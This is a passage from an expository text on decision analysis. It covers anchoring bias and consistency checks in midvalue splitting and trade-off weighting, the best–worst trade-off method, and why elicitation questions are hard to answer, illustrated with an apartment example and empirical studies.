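### Why the check does not catch the bias

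Sun and colleagues included the usual check on the two middle changes, and anyone who found them unequal gave a new midvalue to replace the old one. The differences between the groups therefore remained even after the check. The researchers explain that the check tests only whether a person's answers agree with one another. If the first midvalue is too high, the other two shift with it, because the person uses it to find them.

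In the apartment example, suppose a high starting point leads the decision maker to say €1,063 instead of €1,000, a shift of 7% of the rent range. If she then splits the two halves accurately, she will give €1,267 and €819 instead of €1,230 and €790. In the check, she compares the cut from €1,267 to €1,063 with the cut from €1,063 to €819. By her original scores, these cuts are worth 0.22 and 0.28 of the value range, and she could easily call them equal. Even if she notices the difference, she will make the cuts equal by changing €1,063 to €1,032, which removes only half of the error.

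### What the remedies achieved

The three middle rows of the table show the two remedies that Sun and colleagues tried, which were to suggest no midvalue or to suggest both a low and a high one, in either order. For rent, all three averages fell between those of the low and high groups. For the commute, the averages of the two groups given both suggestions were no higher than the low group's, and the overall difference among the five groups fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence about remedies is weaker there. The researchers found no significant difference between the remedies on either attribute.

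They concluded that both remedies work, but less extreme answers are not necessarily more accurate. As they acknowledge, people may construct their preferences while answering, in which case there is no true midvalue to compare the averages with. If the group without suggestions is the benchmark, nearly all of the bias came from the high suggestions, because the low group's averages were only 0.01 below the benchmark on each attribute.

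The simplest remedy is to leave out the starting point. Suggesting two midvalues instead takes extra questions, and people may overcorrect if one of them seems implausible. An analyst using the lock-step method can't leave out the starting point, because they have to choose the first step. Sun and colleagues expect the size of that step to influence the answers too, but they did not test this.

### How far the bias carries into the scores of options

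The third apartment had an average value of 0.52 in the low group and 0.59 in the high group. Its value was below 0.5 for 33% of the low group but only 13% of the high group, the pattern anchoring would produce. However, all five averages were significantly above 0.5, including the 0.54 in the group that received no suggestions. Only 38 of the 320 participants had a value of exactly 0.5. So people's midvalues often disagreed with their earlier matching answers, and anchoring can explain only part of the disagreement.

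Sun and colleagues warn that the distortion could be larger in real decisions, which usually involve more attributes. But a shift of 0.07 in an option's value doesn't necessarily change the ranking, because the other options shift as well. Suppose the decision maker's midvalues move by as much as the gap between the low and high groups, to €1,063 for rent and 9.5 km for the commute. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A rises from 0.40 to 0.45, B from 0.45 to 0.47 and C from 0.63 to 0.65. C still ranks first by a wide margin, but B's lead over A falls by half. A gains the most because it is in the middle of both ranges, where the scores move furthest, while the scores at the ends stay fixed. A high starting point on attributes like these therefore favours compromise options, and could determine the choice when options are close in value.

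### How many people could not answer

The experiment also indicates how hard midvalue questions are. Sun and colleagues recruited 440 people, of whom 404 finished the questionnaire. They excluded 84 of these (21%) for giving midvalues outside the range or the same number for all three, even though they had run two pilot studies to improve the wording and given every participant a practice example. Of the 320 people left in the analysis, 68% had a bachelor's or master's degree.

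The participants worked online and had no one to ask. An analyst in the room would notice if someone gave a midvalue of €1,600 in a range that stops at €1,500, and could explain the question again. The researchers could only exclude people whose answers made no sense, and some of the remaining 320 may have misunderstood the question but still given a plausible number.

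## Setting weights with trade-off questions

The scores from midvalue splitting can't be added together until they are weighted. A rent of €1,000 and a commute of 9 km both score 0.5 because each is worth half of its own range, but the decision maker may care much more about one range than the other. Weights put the scores on a common scale. Morton compares them to exchange rates between currencies. Keeney and Raiffa find the weights with the trade-off procedure, a short series of matching questions about extreme options.

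### The procedure

*Best-worst Tradeoff method* (Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei, 2022) divides the procedure into three parts: ordering the attributes, finding indifference values and solving for the weights.

To order the attributes, the analyst describes one imaginary apartment for each of them, with that attribute at its best level and the others at their worst:

- €600, 15 km from work, 500 m from the shops
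- €1,500, 5 km from work, 500 m from the shops
- €1,500, 15 km from work, 100 m from the shops

The decision maker ranks them in the order listed. The worst levels add nothing, so the value of each apartment is the weight of the one attribute at its best level. Her ranking of the apartments is therefore a ranking of the weights, with rent at the top and shops at the bottom.

The analyst then asks how much of an improvement in rent would match a full improvement in each of the other attributes:

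> "One apartment costs €1,500 and is 5 km from work. Another is 15 km from work. Both are 500 m from the shops. At what rent would the second be exactly as good as the first?"

She says €1,000. The analyst then asks the same kind of question about distance to the shops, comparing a €1,500 apartment 100 m from the shops with a cheaper one 500 m away, both 15 km from work. She says €1,230.

Each answer gives an equation. In the first pair, the apartment at €1,500 has only its commute in its favour, so its value is the commute weight. The other apartment has only its rent in its favour, so its value is the rent weight times the score of €1,000. In general, if B is the top attribute and x is the level of B that matches a full improvement in attribute k, then

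w_k = w_B × v_B(x)

A rent of €1,000 scores 0.5 and a rent of €1,230 scores 0.25, so the commute weight is half the rent weight and the shops weight is a quarter of it. The weights must add up to 1, so the rent weight is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 4/7. The commute weight is then 2/7 and the shops weight 1/7.

| | Rent (weight 4/7) | Commute (weight 2/7) | Shops (weight 1/7) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
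| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

C comes first, but its lead over B is only 0.07.

The analyst needs the ranking before the matching to know which attribute to adjust. A full improvement in rent is worth more to the decision maker than a full improvement in any other attribute, so some smaller improvement in rent will always give a match. If the analyst adjusted the distance to the shops instead, there might be no match, because even shops 100 m away would not make up for paying €1,500 instead of €600.

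The analyst can approach the indifference value from either end of the range. In Morton's example of the two flats, which starts from the best price, the buyer reaches indifference at £180,000. That price scores halfway between the worst and best prices, so floor area gets half the weight of cost.

Keeney used the same steps to find the ratios between weights at Woodward-Clyde, the engineering firm with the problem over base pay, although he was building a utility function. Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firm's companies, ranked ten imaginary outcomes, each with one attribute at its best and the other nine at their worst. He put retained earnings first and formal training second. He then answered nine matching questions. For example, he judged that raising retained earnings from their lowest level to 3% of fees was as good as raising the growth of the retirement plan from its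 lowest level to its highest. On his curve for retained earnings, 3% scored 0.66, so the retirement plan got 0.66 times the weight of retained earnings.

Two years earlier, a planning committee had given formal training a weight of 0.075, half the weight it gave the range of services the firm offered. Keeney says one fault of those weights was that the committee had not explicitly considered the range of each attribute. Formal training ranked much higher in Nair's weights, but the two sets aren't strictly comparable because several attributes and ranges had changed in between and Nair was one person.

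The imaginary options can look absurd, since few people would consider paying €1,500 for an apartment 15 km from work. Liang and colleagues point out that the levels the two options share needn't be the worst ones. When asking about rent and commute, for example, the analyst could put both apartments 300 m from the shops. They also cite experiments by Vetschera, Weitzl and Wolfsteiner in which options with extreme levels may have made people's answers more consistent.

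### Check questions

The two matching answers can't contradict each other, so the analyst gets a precise set of weights even from someone who answers carelessly. The analyst can detect a mistake only by asking another question.

The natural question here compares the two attributes that the decision maker has not yet traded against each other. If two apartments both cost €1,500, what commute would make one that is 500 m from the shops as good as one that is 15 km from work and 100 m from the shops? Her shops weight is half her commute weight, so the predicted answer is the commute that scores 0.5, which is 9 km.

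Suppose she says 12 km. A commute of 12 km scores 0.25, so the shops weight is now a quarter of the commute weight instead of half. No set of weights fits all three answers, but any two of them give a solution:

| Answers used | Rent weight | Commute weight | Shops weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 and €1,230 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| €1,000 and 12 km | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
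| €1,230 and 12 km | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

If the analyst keeps her answer about rent and commute and uses the new, contradictory answer for the shops, C loses its lead and ties with B. If the analyst instead drops the answer about rent and commute, C wins easily, but the resulting weights make a full rent improvement and a full commute improvement equally valuable, even though she ranked rent first.

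Nothing in the numbers identifies the wrong answer. The analyst has to show her the conflict and ask her to think again.

Answers from earlier stages can also be used to check the weights, without asking more questions. Her €840 answer, combined with the curved scores, gives a commute weight of 0.76 times the rent weight. Her lock-step answers give 0.6 times, and the trade-off procedure gives 0.5. With the shops weight kept at a quarter of the rent weight, C comes first in all three cases, so this disagreement matters less than the one about the shops.

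Keeney and Raiffa saw the problem and wrote that "it may be desirable to ask additional questions", which would produce more equations than unknowns. Liang and colleagues object that this gives the analyst no guidance on how many questions to add, or which ones. Citing Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002), they also report that analysts often skip consistency checks. One reason may be that two aims of a good assessment conflict. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), Keeney wanted analysts to check the numbers for internal consistency, but also to ask as few questions as possible.

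### The best–worst trade-off method

Liang and colleagues propose a fixed set of extra questions. In their best–worst trade-off method, the analyst first matches on the top attribute as usual. Then the analyst works from the bottom attribute, asking how much of an improvement in each other attribute would match a full improvement in the bottom one. ("Best" and "worst" in the name refer to the attributes with the largest and smallest weights.)

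For the apartments, the second set of questions is about what rent and what commute would make up for the full improvement in the shops. The decision maker has already answered both, with €1,230 and 12 km. The comparison between the top and bottom attributes is in both sets, so using both takes 2n − 3 questions for n attributes, instead of n − 1 for one set. Three attributes require three questions instead of two, and ten require 17 instead of nine, though comparing every pair of the ten would take 45.

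The method grew out of Jafar Rezaei's best–worst method, in which people rate from 1 to 9 how much more important one attribute is than another. Matching questions make people consider the ranges systematically, which that scale doesn't, because they include the worst and best levels.

Her three answers now give three equations:

- w_rent = 2 × w_commute
- w_rent = 4 × w_shops
- w_commute = 4 × w_shops

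Since the equations can't all be true, the analyst looks for the weights that make the largest error as small as possible. These weights are 5/9 for rent, 3/9 for the commute and 1/9 for the shops, and they leave each equation off by 1/9. The values are then 0.44 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.58 for C, so C leads by 0.08.

These weights are a compromise and match none of her answers exactly. They imply answers of €916, €1,284 and 11 km, whereas she gave €1,000, €1,230 and 12 km.

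Other ways of fitting the weights give different compromises. Liang and colleagues also offer a version that measures the violations as errors in the ratios between weights. For the apartments, it gives weights of 0.51, 0.37 and 0.11, and C's lead grows to 0.14. *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (2023) reports that a fit of this kind can have several equally good solutions in the original best–worst method. It favours a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the ratios, which always has a single solution and is easy to compute. For her answers, this fit gives weights of 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and C leads by 0.09. C ranks first each time, but if the scores were closer, the analyst's choice of formula could change which apartment ranks first.

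The extra answers also let the analyst measure how much the two sets disagree. Her first answer gives rent twice the weight of the commute, and her third gives the commute 4 times the weight of the shops. Rent should therefore have 8 times the weight of the shops, but she put it at 4 times. Liang and colleagues divide this gap of 4 by the largest gap they allow for, which here is 4² − 4 = 12, and get a ratio of 0.33.

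To decide how much disagreement to tolerate, Liang and colleagues generated thousands of random sets of answers, half of which ordered the attributes the same way from both ends. They set each limit so that it would wrongly reject as many sets that agreed on the order as it would wrongly accept sets that didn't. The limits cover four or more attributes and range from 0.31 to 0.41. For four attributes, when the top one has 4 times the weight of the bottom one, the limit is 0.32, so her answers would narrowly fail. But the two kinds of random answers overlap heavily, and they say the limits are not a strict rule for accepting or rejecting answers.

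The method was tried on a choice among seven European ports, compared on six attributes. The decision maker was a manager at a company in the port business who already knew methods of this kind. She gave two sets of answers, working from opposite ends of the attribute order, and the two sets ranked the attributes differently. The analysts showed her where the answers conflicted and which answers would be acceptable. She then changed only three answers, all in the second set. The revised answers passed the consistency check, and Rotterdam ranked first.

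One of the changes was very large. She had said that improving a port's reputation from 3.8 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale would match the full improvement in customs service, and she then lowered the 5.2 to 4.2. By her own scores, this cut the improvement from 0.54 to 0.13 of the reputation range. She may have misunderstood the question the first time, but she also knew which answers would pass, so her final consistency is weak evidence that the numbers reflect a settled preference.

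### Matching from the top and from the bottom

Liang and colleagues' second reason for asking from both ends was that it might reduce anchoring. If people answer a matching question by starting from the worst level and improving it until the two options seem equal, they may stop too soon and name an improvement that is too small.

The effect on the weights depends on which attribute the decision maker adjusts. If she improves the rent to match a full improvement in the commute and stops too soon, the commute looks less valuable than it is, and its weight comes out too low. If she improves the commute to match a full improvement in the distance to shops and stops too soon, a small improvement in the commute looks as valuable as much closer shops, and the commute's weight comes out too high. Her answer of 12 km instead of 9 km fits this pattern, since she moved 3 km from the worst level when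 her other answers implied 6 km.

In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested the prediction on 336 people. The online questionnaire was the same one used for the midvalue experiment, but this part posed a separate problem, with the three attributes and ranges used here. Each person ranked the three extreme apartments, answered the three matching questions and then gave midvalues for the scores. Rent was the top attribute for 85% of them. The researchers computed three sets of weights for each person and averaged them by rank, so "top" means whichever attribute each person put first.

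| Questions used | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on the top attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Matching against the bottom attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both (best–worst trade-off) | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The differences between the first two rows are in the predicted direction and statistically clear for all three attributes. The middle attribute's weight differed by 0.06 on average between the two versions, but the gap was much larger for some participants, including one for whom it was 0.66.

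The combined weights for the top and middle attributes lie between those from the other two methods. For the top attribute, the difference between the combined method and matching on the top attribute was significant in a test that compared each person's weights directly, but not in another test. The bottom weight is the same in the last two rows because, with only three attributes, the combined fit always gives the bottom attribute the weight it gets from the bottom questions. The experiment therefore could not test whether combining helps with the bottom weight.

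To see whether the differences matter for decisions, the researchers generated 100 random sets of five options and ranked each set with every participant's weights. The rankings from the top and bottom questions had an average correlation of 0.69, so about one and a half of the ten pairs of options changed places. The combined method's rankings were closer to each of the others, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.87. For someone choosing a single apartment, a change in the ranking matters only if it affects which option is best.

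Participant 64's answers resemble those in the apartment example. This person matched a full commute improvement with a rent of €1,000, and a full shops improvement with a rent of €1,200 and with a commute of 10 km. The top questions gave a commute weight of 0.250, the bottom questions gave 0.286, and both together gave 0.264.

Sun and colleagues use this case to illustrate anchoring, but an error in the scores could explain it instead. The calculation uses a score of 0.5 for 10 km, taken from the participant's midvalues. If 10 km had scored 0.6, the three matching answers would have agreed perfectly. In the midvalue experiment, people's midvalues often disagreed with their matching answers, so an error of this size would not be surprising.

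### Is the bias removed or averaged?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the best–worst trade-off method reduces anchoring effectively, because its weights fall between the two extremes. But a fit that spreads the disagreement over all the answers will usually produce weights between the extremes, whatever caused the disagreement. Those weights would be an improvement only if the right weights also lie between the extremes.

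The two errors may not offset each other. The argument that they do treats the answer shared by both sets, the one comparing the top and bottom attributes, as fixed. But people also give that answer by adjusting a level, so they could stop too soon there as well. Suppose the decision maker's true weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and she always adjusts the level only 80% of the way, measured in value. She then says €1,092 instead of €1,000, €1,284 instead of €1,230, and 10.2 km instead of 9 km.

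| | Rent | Commute | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Matching on the top attribute | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Matching against the bottom attribute | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.118 |
| Both | 0.621 | 0.261 | 0.118 |

All three methods give rent too much weight and the shops too little. Combining the answers can't correct this, because both sets contain the same error. For rent and commute, the bottom questions alone give more accurate weights than the combined method.

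The combined method can also spread an error in one answer. If 12 km was her only error, the usual procedure gave exactly the right weights, and adding the third answer made them worse.

It is also uncertain whether anchoring caused the differences. Suppose everyone in a group has true weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and is imprecise but not biased. They all give the right answer of €1,230 for the shops. For the commute, the right answer is €1,000, but half say €1,230 and half say €790. When they match the commute to the shops, the right answer is 9 km, but half say 12 km and half say 7 km. In terms of value, the errors are equally large in both directions, and each person's error on one question is unrelated to their error on the other.

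| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on the top attribute, experiment | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Matching on the top attribute, imaginary crowd | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.146 |
| Matching against the bottom attribute, experiment | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Matching against the bottom attribute, imaginary crowd | 0.538 | 0.327 | 0.135 |

The crowd shows the same pattern without any anchoring, because the analyst divides by the score when working from the bottom attribute, so equal errors in the score don't cancel. The right answer, 9 km, makes the commute weight 2 times the shops weight. An answer of 12 km makes it 4 times and an answer of 7 km makes it 1.33 times, which average 2.67. Comparing each person's own weights doesn't fix this either, since three out of four people in the crowd would get a higher commute weight from the bottom questions.

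The close match in the table is partly luck, because the real participants had different weights and made different errors. They may still have been anchored, but the table shows that ordinary imprecision can produce differences of this size and direction. The evidence for anchoring is therefore weaker here than in the midvalue experiment, where the researchers randomly assigned people to different starting points.

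If imprecision is the main cause, the best–worst trade-off method is still useful because it collects more information. In the imaginary crowd, the combined method (in the version that gave 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9) estimates the commute weight with an average error of 0.08. The average error is 0.10 using only the top questions and 0.12 using only the bottom questions.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some participants start from the best level and make it worse, as Morton's buyer does. Anchoring should then reverse the pattern, so that the top questions give a higher middle weight than the bottom ones. Imprecision alone should leave the pattern unchanged.

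## Why complete answers are hard to give

In the trade-off procedure, the decision maker has to name many exact levels, such as rents and distances, at which she finds two things equally good. With n attributes, the analyst needs three midvalues for each attribute and n − 1 matching answers for the weights, or 4n − 1 levels in all. That is 11 levels for three attributes and 39 for ten. The apartment example needed only eight because the distance to the shops required no midvalues.

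These figures leave out the checks. The table adds one question for each pair in the shortest chain of independence tests, one check of the two middle changes on each attribute, and the extra matching answers for the best–worst trade-off method.

| | Three attributes | Ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Midvalues | 9 | 30 |
| Matching answers for the weights | 2 | 9 |
| Independence tests | 2 | 9 |
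| Midvalue checks | 3 | 10 |
| Extra matching answers | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 66 |

Few people can name an indifference value straight away, so the analyst often has to search for it with choice questions. If each choice halves the remaining range, five choices narrow a €900 range of rents to about €28. At that rate, the 39 basic answers for ten attributes would take 195 choices.

In *Avaliação do procedimento tradeoff de elicitação de preferências em decisão multiatributo*, a thesis on how people cope with the trade-off procedure, Pereira (2020) reports the case of a decision maker choosing among five suppliers of iron pellets for a steelworks. The suppliers differed in price, quality, reliability and delivery time. The software assumed straight-line scores, so it needed only three indifference values for the weights, but the decision maker had to make 13 choices to find them.

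Pereira recommends limiting a problem to five or six attributes, and splitting ranges only when the decision maker doubts that a straight line fits. With six attributes, using straight lines throughout cuts the number of basic answers from 23 to five. But if a straight line fits badly, using it can rank the wrong option first.

The burden also deters analysts. In *Ameliorating Mental Mistakes in Tradeoff Studies*, Smith, Son and colleagues (2007) looked for errors of judgement in about 200 engineering trade-off studies. They say that testing Keeney and Raiffa's independence conditions or measuring the inputs is expensive and difficult in practice.

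### What makes a single question hard

Besides the length of the process, the individual questions are hard to answer. For example, the question used to set the commute's weight compares a €1,500 apartment 5 km from work with a cheaper one 15 km away. To answer it, the decision maker has to picture two apartments she would probably never consider, weigh a gain on one attribute against a loss on another, and express the result as a number.

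Naming an exact number is itself difficult. Someone looking for an apartment often accepts or rejects rents, but rarely has to name the rent that would leave her indifferent. Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson write in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation* that people are often unfamiliar with the exact numbers that decision methods require, or reluctant to state them. They suggest this is one reason so few of the methods have spread in practice.

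The extreme levels may matter less than one would expect. *Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty* reports experiments in which people judged options described by several attributes. They took longer and made larger errors when an option was good on some attributes and bad on others, but were faster and more accurate when the levels were very high or very low. An apartment at €1,500 and 5 km from work has both conflicting attributes and extreme levels, so the conflict should make it harder to judge and the extreme levels should make it easier. These results fit the experiments by Vetschera and colleagues, so milder levels would make the questions more realistic without necessarily making them easier.

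### Measuring how hard a comparison is

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a formula for the difficulty of a comparison. It divides the difference in total value between two options by the sum of their differences on the separate attributes, ignoring signs:

ratio = |V(x) − V(y)| / Σ |wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) − wᵢvᵢ(yᵢ)|

The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other, because all the differences favor the same option, and 0 when the advantages and disadvantages cancel out exactly. In their model, people choose the better option more often when the ratio is higher, and at 0 they are equally likely to choose either one.

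The three apartments show how this differs from simply asking how close two options are. With the weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 from the trade-off procedure, the ratios are:

| Comparison | Difference in value | Sum of differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Apartments A and B differ in value by the same small amount as B and C. But A and B are fairly similar, while B and C differ a lot on all three attributes, so the decision maker has much more to weigh up when she compares B and C.

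Comparisons with fewer differences also score better on this measure. In Shubatt and Yang's example, three attributes count equally, and an option at (10, 7, 9) is compared with one at (3, 15, 5). The first is better by 3 in total, but the differences add up to 19, so the ratio is 0.16. If the first option is changed to (3, 14, 9), it is still better by 3, but the differences add up to only 5, so the ratio rises to 0.6. Keeney and Raiffa's questions already keep the differences few by changing only two attributes at a time.

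Even so, a matching question is about as hard as a question can be by this measure, because it asks the decision maker to find the point where the ratio is 0. Suppose the analyst searches for her €1,000 answer by offering her the apartment 15 km from work at various rents, against the one at €1,500 and 5 km:

| Rent of the apartment 15 km from work | Ratio | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| €1,500 | 1 | 5 km |
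| €1,230 | 0.33 | 5 km |
| €1,000 | 0 | Indifferent |
| €900 | 0.11 | 15 km |
| €790 | 0.20 | 15 km |
| €600 | 0.33 | 15 km |

The first choice is trivial because the rents are equal. As the search approaches €1,000, the analyst learns more from each choice, but the choices become harder to make.

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure with choices between phone plans. The plans had two to four attributes, such as a monthly fee and a charge for data, and participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. In every choice, one plan was cheaper for that customer, and participants could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. Each participant made 50 choices, and some problems came up twice.

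People changed their answer about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. At those ratios they also made more errors, took longer and felt less certain. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for the difference in cost between the plans, so closeness in cost alone doesn't explain them.

Since every problem had a correct answer, the errors can't have come from uncertainty about what the customer wanted. People had trouble adding up the advantages and disadvantages. A decision maker assessing her own preferences has this difficulty and must also decide how much each attribute matters to her. But comparing phone plans is mostly mental arithmetic, and she may judge a longer commute in some other way. The experiment also asked only for choices, so it doesn't show how much harder it is to name an exact value.

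### Larichev's classification of judgements

Oleg Larichev, a Russian researcher in decision making, broke decision methods down into the elementary judgements they require and asked which ones people can make reliably. Larichev (1987), in *New Directions in Multicriteria Decision Making Research*, calls a judgement "complex" if psychological research shows that people often contradict themselves when making it or fall back on simplified strategies, such as ignoring some attributes. A judgement is "admissible" if research shows that people make it routinely, or with few contradictions and without oversimplifying. Where there was no direct research, he rated the judgement as uncertain and made a provisional guess from similar cases.

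His later review covered 23 kinds of judgement. In *Verbal Decision Analysis*, Moshkovich, Mechitov and Olson summarise its main conclusion, which is that people find it much harder to compare things using numbers than to say which is better. The table combines their list of admissible judgements with Larichev's earlier ratings.

| Judgement | Rating |
|---|---|
| Ranking attributes by importance | Admissible |
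| Comparing levels on one or two attributes, without numbers | Admissible |
| Assigning numerical weights | Complex |
| Naming the exact change on one attribute that makes up for a change on another | Complex |
| Picking the better of two options that differ on many attributes | Complex |

Matching questions and choices between two whole options both require complex judgements. Larichev attributes the difficulty of such choices to short-term memory, which holds only about seven items, while two options with ten attributes each have 20 levels in total. The trade-off procedure asks an easier question in its ranking step, where people judge which of two full improvements is worth more, because this involves only two attributes and no numbers.

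The questions in the table aren't necessarily good ones. People can easily rank attributes by importance even when nobody has told them the ranges. Consistent answers can mislead too, since someone who always picks the cheaper apartment will never contradict herself. For this reason, Larichev argued that researchers must look at the complexity of people's decision rules as well as the stability of their answers.

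Some of the evidence comes from Larichev's own method, ZAPROS, in which people compare two losses described in words. For example, they say whether they would rather a research project went from an absolutely new idea to one with some new elements, or from a high probability of success to a fairly high one. *Method ZAPROS for Multicriteria Alternatives Ranking and the Problem of Incomparability* (Larichev, 2001) reports an experiment from the 1970s with five to seven attributes. People contradicted themselves only once or twice in 50 questions on average, and corrected the contradictions when they saw them.

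In *Numerical vs Cardinal Measurements in Multiattribute Decision-Making*, Larichev and colleagues (1995) had people evaluate the same kind of options with ZAPROS and with two programs that turn judgements into numerical scores and weights. The results of the two numerical programs agreed with each other much less than they agreed with those of ZAPROS. This suggests that the numbers were less stable than the underlying order of the options. But ZAPROS leaves some pairs of options unranked when the answers don't settle them, so there were fewer chances for its results to disagree with the others.

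### What pupils and brain waves can show

Roselli, Pereira and colleagues (2020) tried to observe the effort directly in *Neuroscience experiment applied to investigate decision-maker behavior in the tradeoff elicitation procedure*. They recorded 52 management engineering students as they went through the trade-off procedure. An eye tracker measured the students' pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

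The students' pupil responses increased during the procedure. The researchers took this as a sign of effort and found support for that interpretation in two EEG measures. One was the strength of theta waves, a slow rhythm, at the front of the head. The other was the difference between the left and right sides in alpha waves, a faster rhythm.

Such signals can help an analyst find the most demanding steps without relying on people to notice or admit that they are struggling. But they are easy to disturb, so in her experiments with the procedure, Pereira kept the lighting constant and asked participants about sleep, medication and coffee. Of the 61 students in her first experiment, only 46 had data good enough for the pupil analysis, and only 32 for the analysis that combined pupil and EEG data.

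The signals also can't show whether a student is working hard to decide what she prefers or just to read the two bar charts on the screen. More effort doesn't mean a worse answer either, since someone who types the first number that comes to mind may make little effort. To show that the trade-off procedure is unusually demanding, researchers would have to compare it with another method on the same problem and also check the quality of the answers. Pereira's participants were taking a course on methods of this kind, so people without that training might find the procedure harder. Researchers have since made similar recordings with a more flexible version of the procedure.

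### When the preference is there but hard to find

A decision maker may say "I don't know" or give a vague answer for several reasons. She may have a definite preference but not have managed the effort of working it out. She may have no exact indifference point, only a range of rents over which she can't decide. Or she may object to the exchange itself. The analyst should respond differently in each case.

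The phone plans are a clear case of a preference that is hard to find. Everyone wanted the cheaper plan and had the information they needed, but they still made mistakes when the trade-offs were large. An analyst who suspects this problem can make the comparison easier by changing fewer attributes, starting with levels that are far apart, or doing some of the arithmetic. For someone who commutes 20 days a month, for example, living 10 km further from work adds about 400 km of travel. The analyst can also ask the question again later, without mentioning the first answer.

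An answer that looks confident may hide the same difficulty. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that when people find it hard to compare something with a list of prices, their answers drift towards the middle of the list. Their experiments with delayed payments, which differ in amount and date, fitted this prediction. The middle of a list of rents from €600 to €1,500 is €1,050, close to the €1,000 that the decision maker gave. The analyst can't tell from that answer alone whether she worked it out or had little idea. A second list with a different middle would help, because a well-founded answer should stay the same.

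### When there is only a range

The theory behind the additive value function assumes that the decision maker can compare any two options. If she can't, her preferences are incomplete. Suppose she is choosing between an apartment 5 km from work that rents for €1,500 and another 15 km from work. She would take the farther apartment if its rent were below €960, and the nearer one if the farther apartment's rent were above €1,040. Between those two rents she can't choose, however long she thinks about it.

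This is different from being indifferent. If she were exactly indifferent at €1,000, a rent of €990 would settle the matter. If her preferences are incomplete, she may still be stuck at €990 and at €980. The test isn't conclusive, because someone with a definite preference might also fail to notice the effect of €10 in such a difficult comparison. If the range of rents at which she is stuck narrows as she thinks, that suggests she has a preference that is hard to find, while a range that stays the same suggests incompleteness.

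Luce, Jia and Fischer (2003), in *How Much Do You Like it?*, developed a way to measure such ranges. They asked consumers to evaluate products and put a confidence interval around each judgement, which shows directly how unsure someone feels. Their earlier work had measured this less directly, by how much a person's answers to the same question differed between two occasions. However, a wide interval could mean either that the person has no exact preference or that she has one and isn't sure what it is.

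Many procedures don't accept a range as an answer. The software in Pereira's experiments let people choose only the first option, the second, or "indifferent". Someone who couldn't compare the two would probably have clicked "indifferent", which ended the search and gave the software an equation it treated as exact.

The direction of the search then affects the weights. If the analyst starts at €600 and raises the rent, the decision maker can no longer choose at €960, which makes the commute weight 0.55 times the rent weight. If the analyst starts at €1,500 and lowers the rent, she can no longer choose at €1,040, which makes the commute weight 0.46 times the rent weight. The difference would look like anchoring, even though neither starting point influenced what she thought.

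A better approach is to record both ends of the range and check whether the choice changes within it. With the shops weight at a quarter of the rent weight, C comes first for every value from €960 to €1,040. B would overtake it only if her indifference value were above about €1,150. Pressing her for an exact figure would waste effort and might produce a number she doesn't believe in.

### When the decision maker refuses the exchange

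Some questions are upsetting or offensive. Suppose one of the attributes is damp, and the decision maker has a son with asthma. The analyst asks what cut in rent would make up for moving from a dry apartment to a damp one. The mother might have an answer but hate to say it, because it puts a price on her son's health. Or she might hold that no amount of money could make up for the damp. Psychologists often call values of this second kind protected or sacred.

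Even ordinary trade-offs may involve emotion. Pereira describes a brain-imaging study by Park and colleagues in which people judged combinations of good and bad attributes. The task activated the amygdala and part of the cingulate cortex, which are associated with emotion. But this activity doesn't show that the participants were distressed, and they weren't refusing to answer.

The analyst should first find out what the decision maker means by "no amount". They may mean only that no rent between €600 and €1,500 would make up for the damp. In that case, the full change in damp has a larger weight than the full change in rent, and the analyst can instead ask what increase in damp would cancel out the full rent cut.

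If she means that no saving would be large enough, her preference violates the Archimedean condition, and an additive value function can't represent it. If the analyst enters a very large number instead, the resulting weights will depend on that made-up number.

Treating a damp-free apartment as a requirement makes more sense than asking the mother to put a price on damp. The analyst removes the damp apartments and assesses trade-offs among the rest. If she finds it painful to trade damp against rent but doesn't rule it out, the analyst can explain why the question matters and ask her to choose between actual apartments instead. She may also be willing to trade rent against small differences in damp that wouldn't affect her son.

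But a requirement can be too strict. If every apartment she can afford has some damp, requiring no damp leaves her nothing to choose from. She then has to decide how much damp she can accept, and the analyst should tell her so instead of hiding the decision in a weight.

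## Why answers contradict one another

A decision maker who can and will answer every question may still give answers that no set of weights can fit. This happened when she said 12 km although her other answers implied 9 km. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) divides a stated preference into the person's true preference, the effect of irrelevant features of the situation, and random noise. Irrelevant features push answers in a particular direction while noise scatters them, so the analyst needs a different remedy for each.

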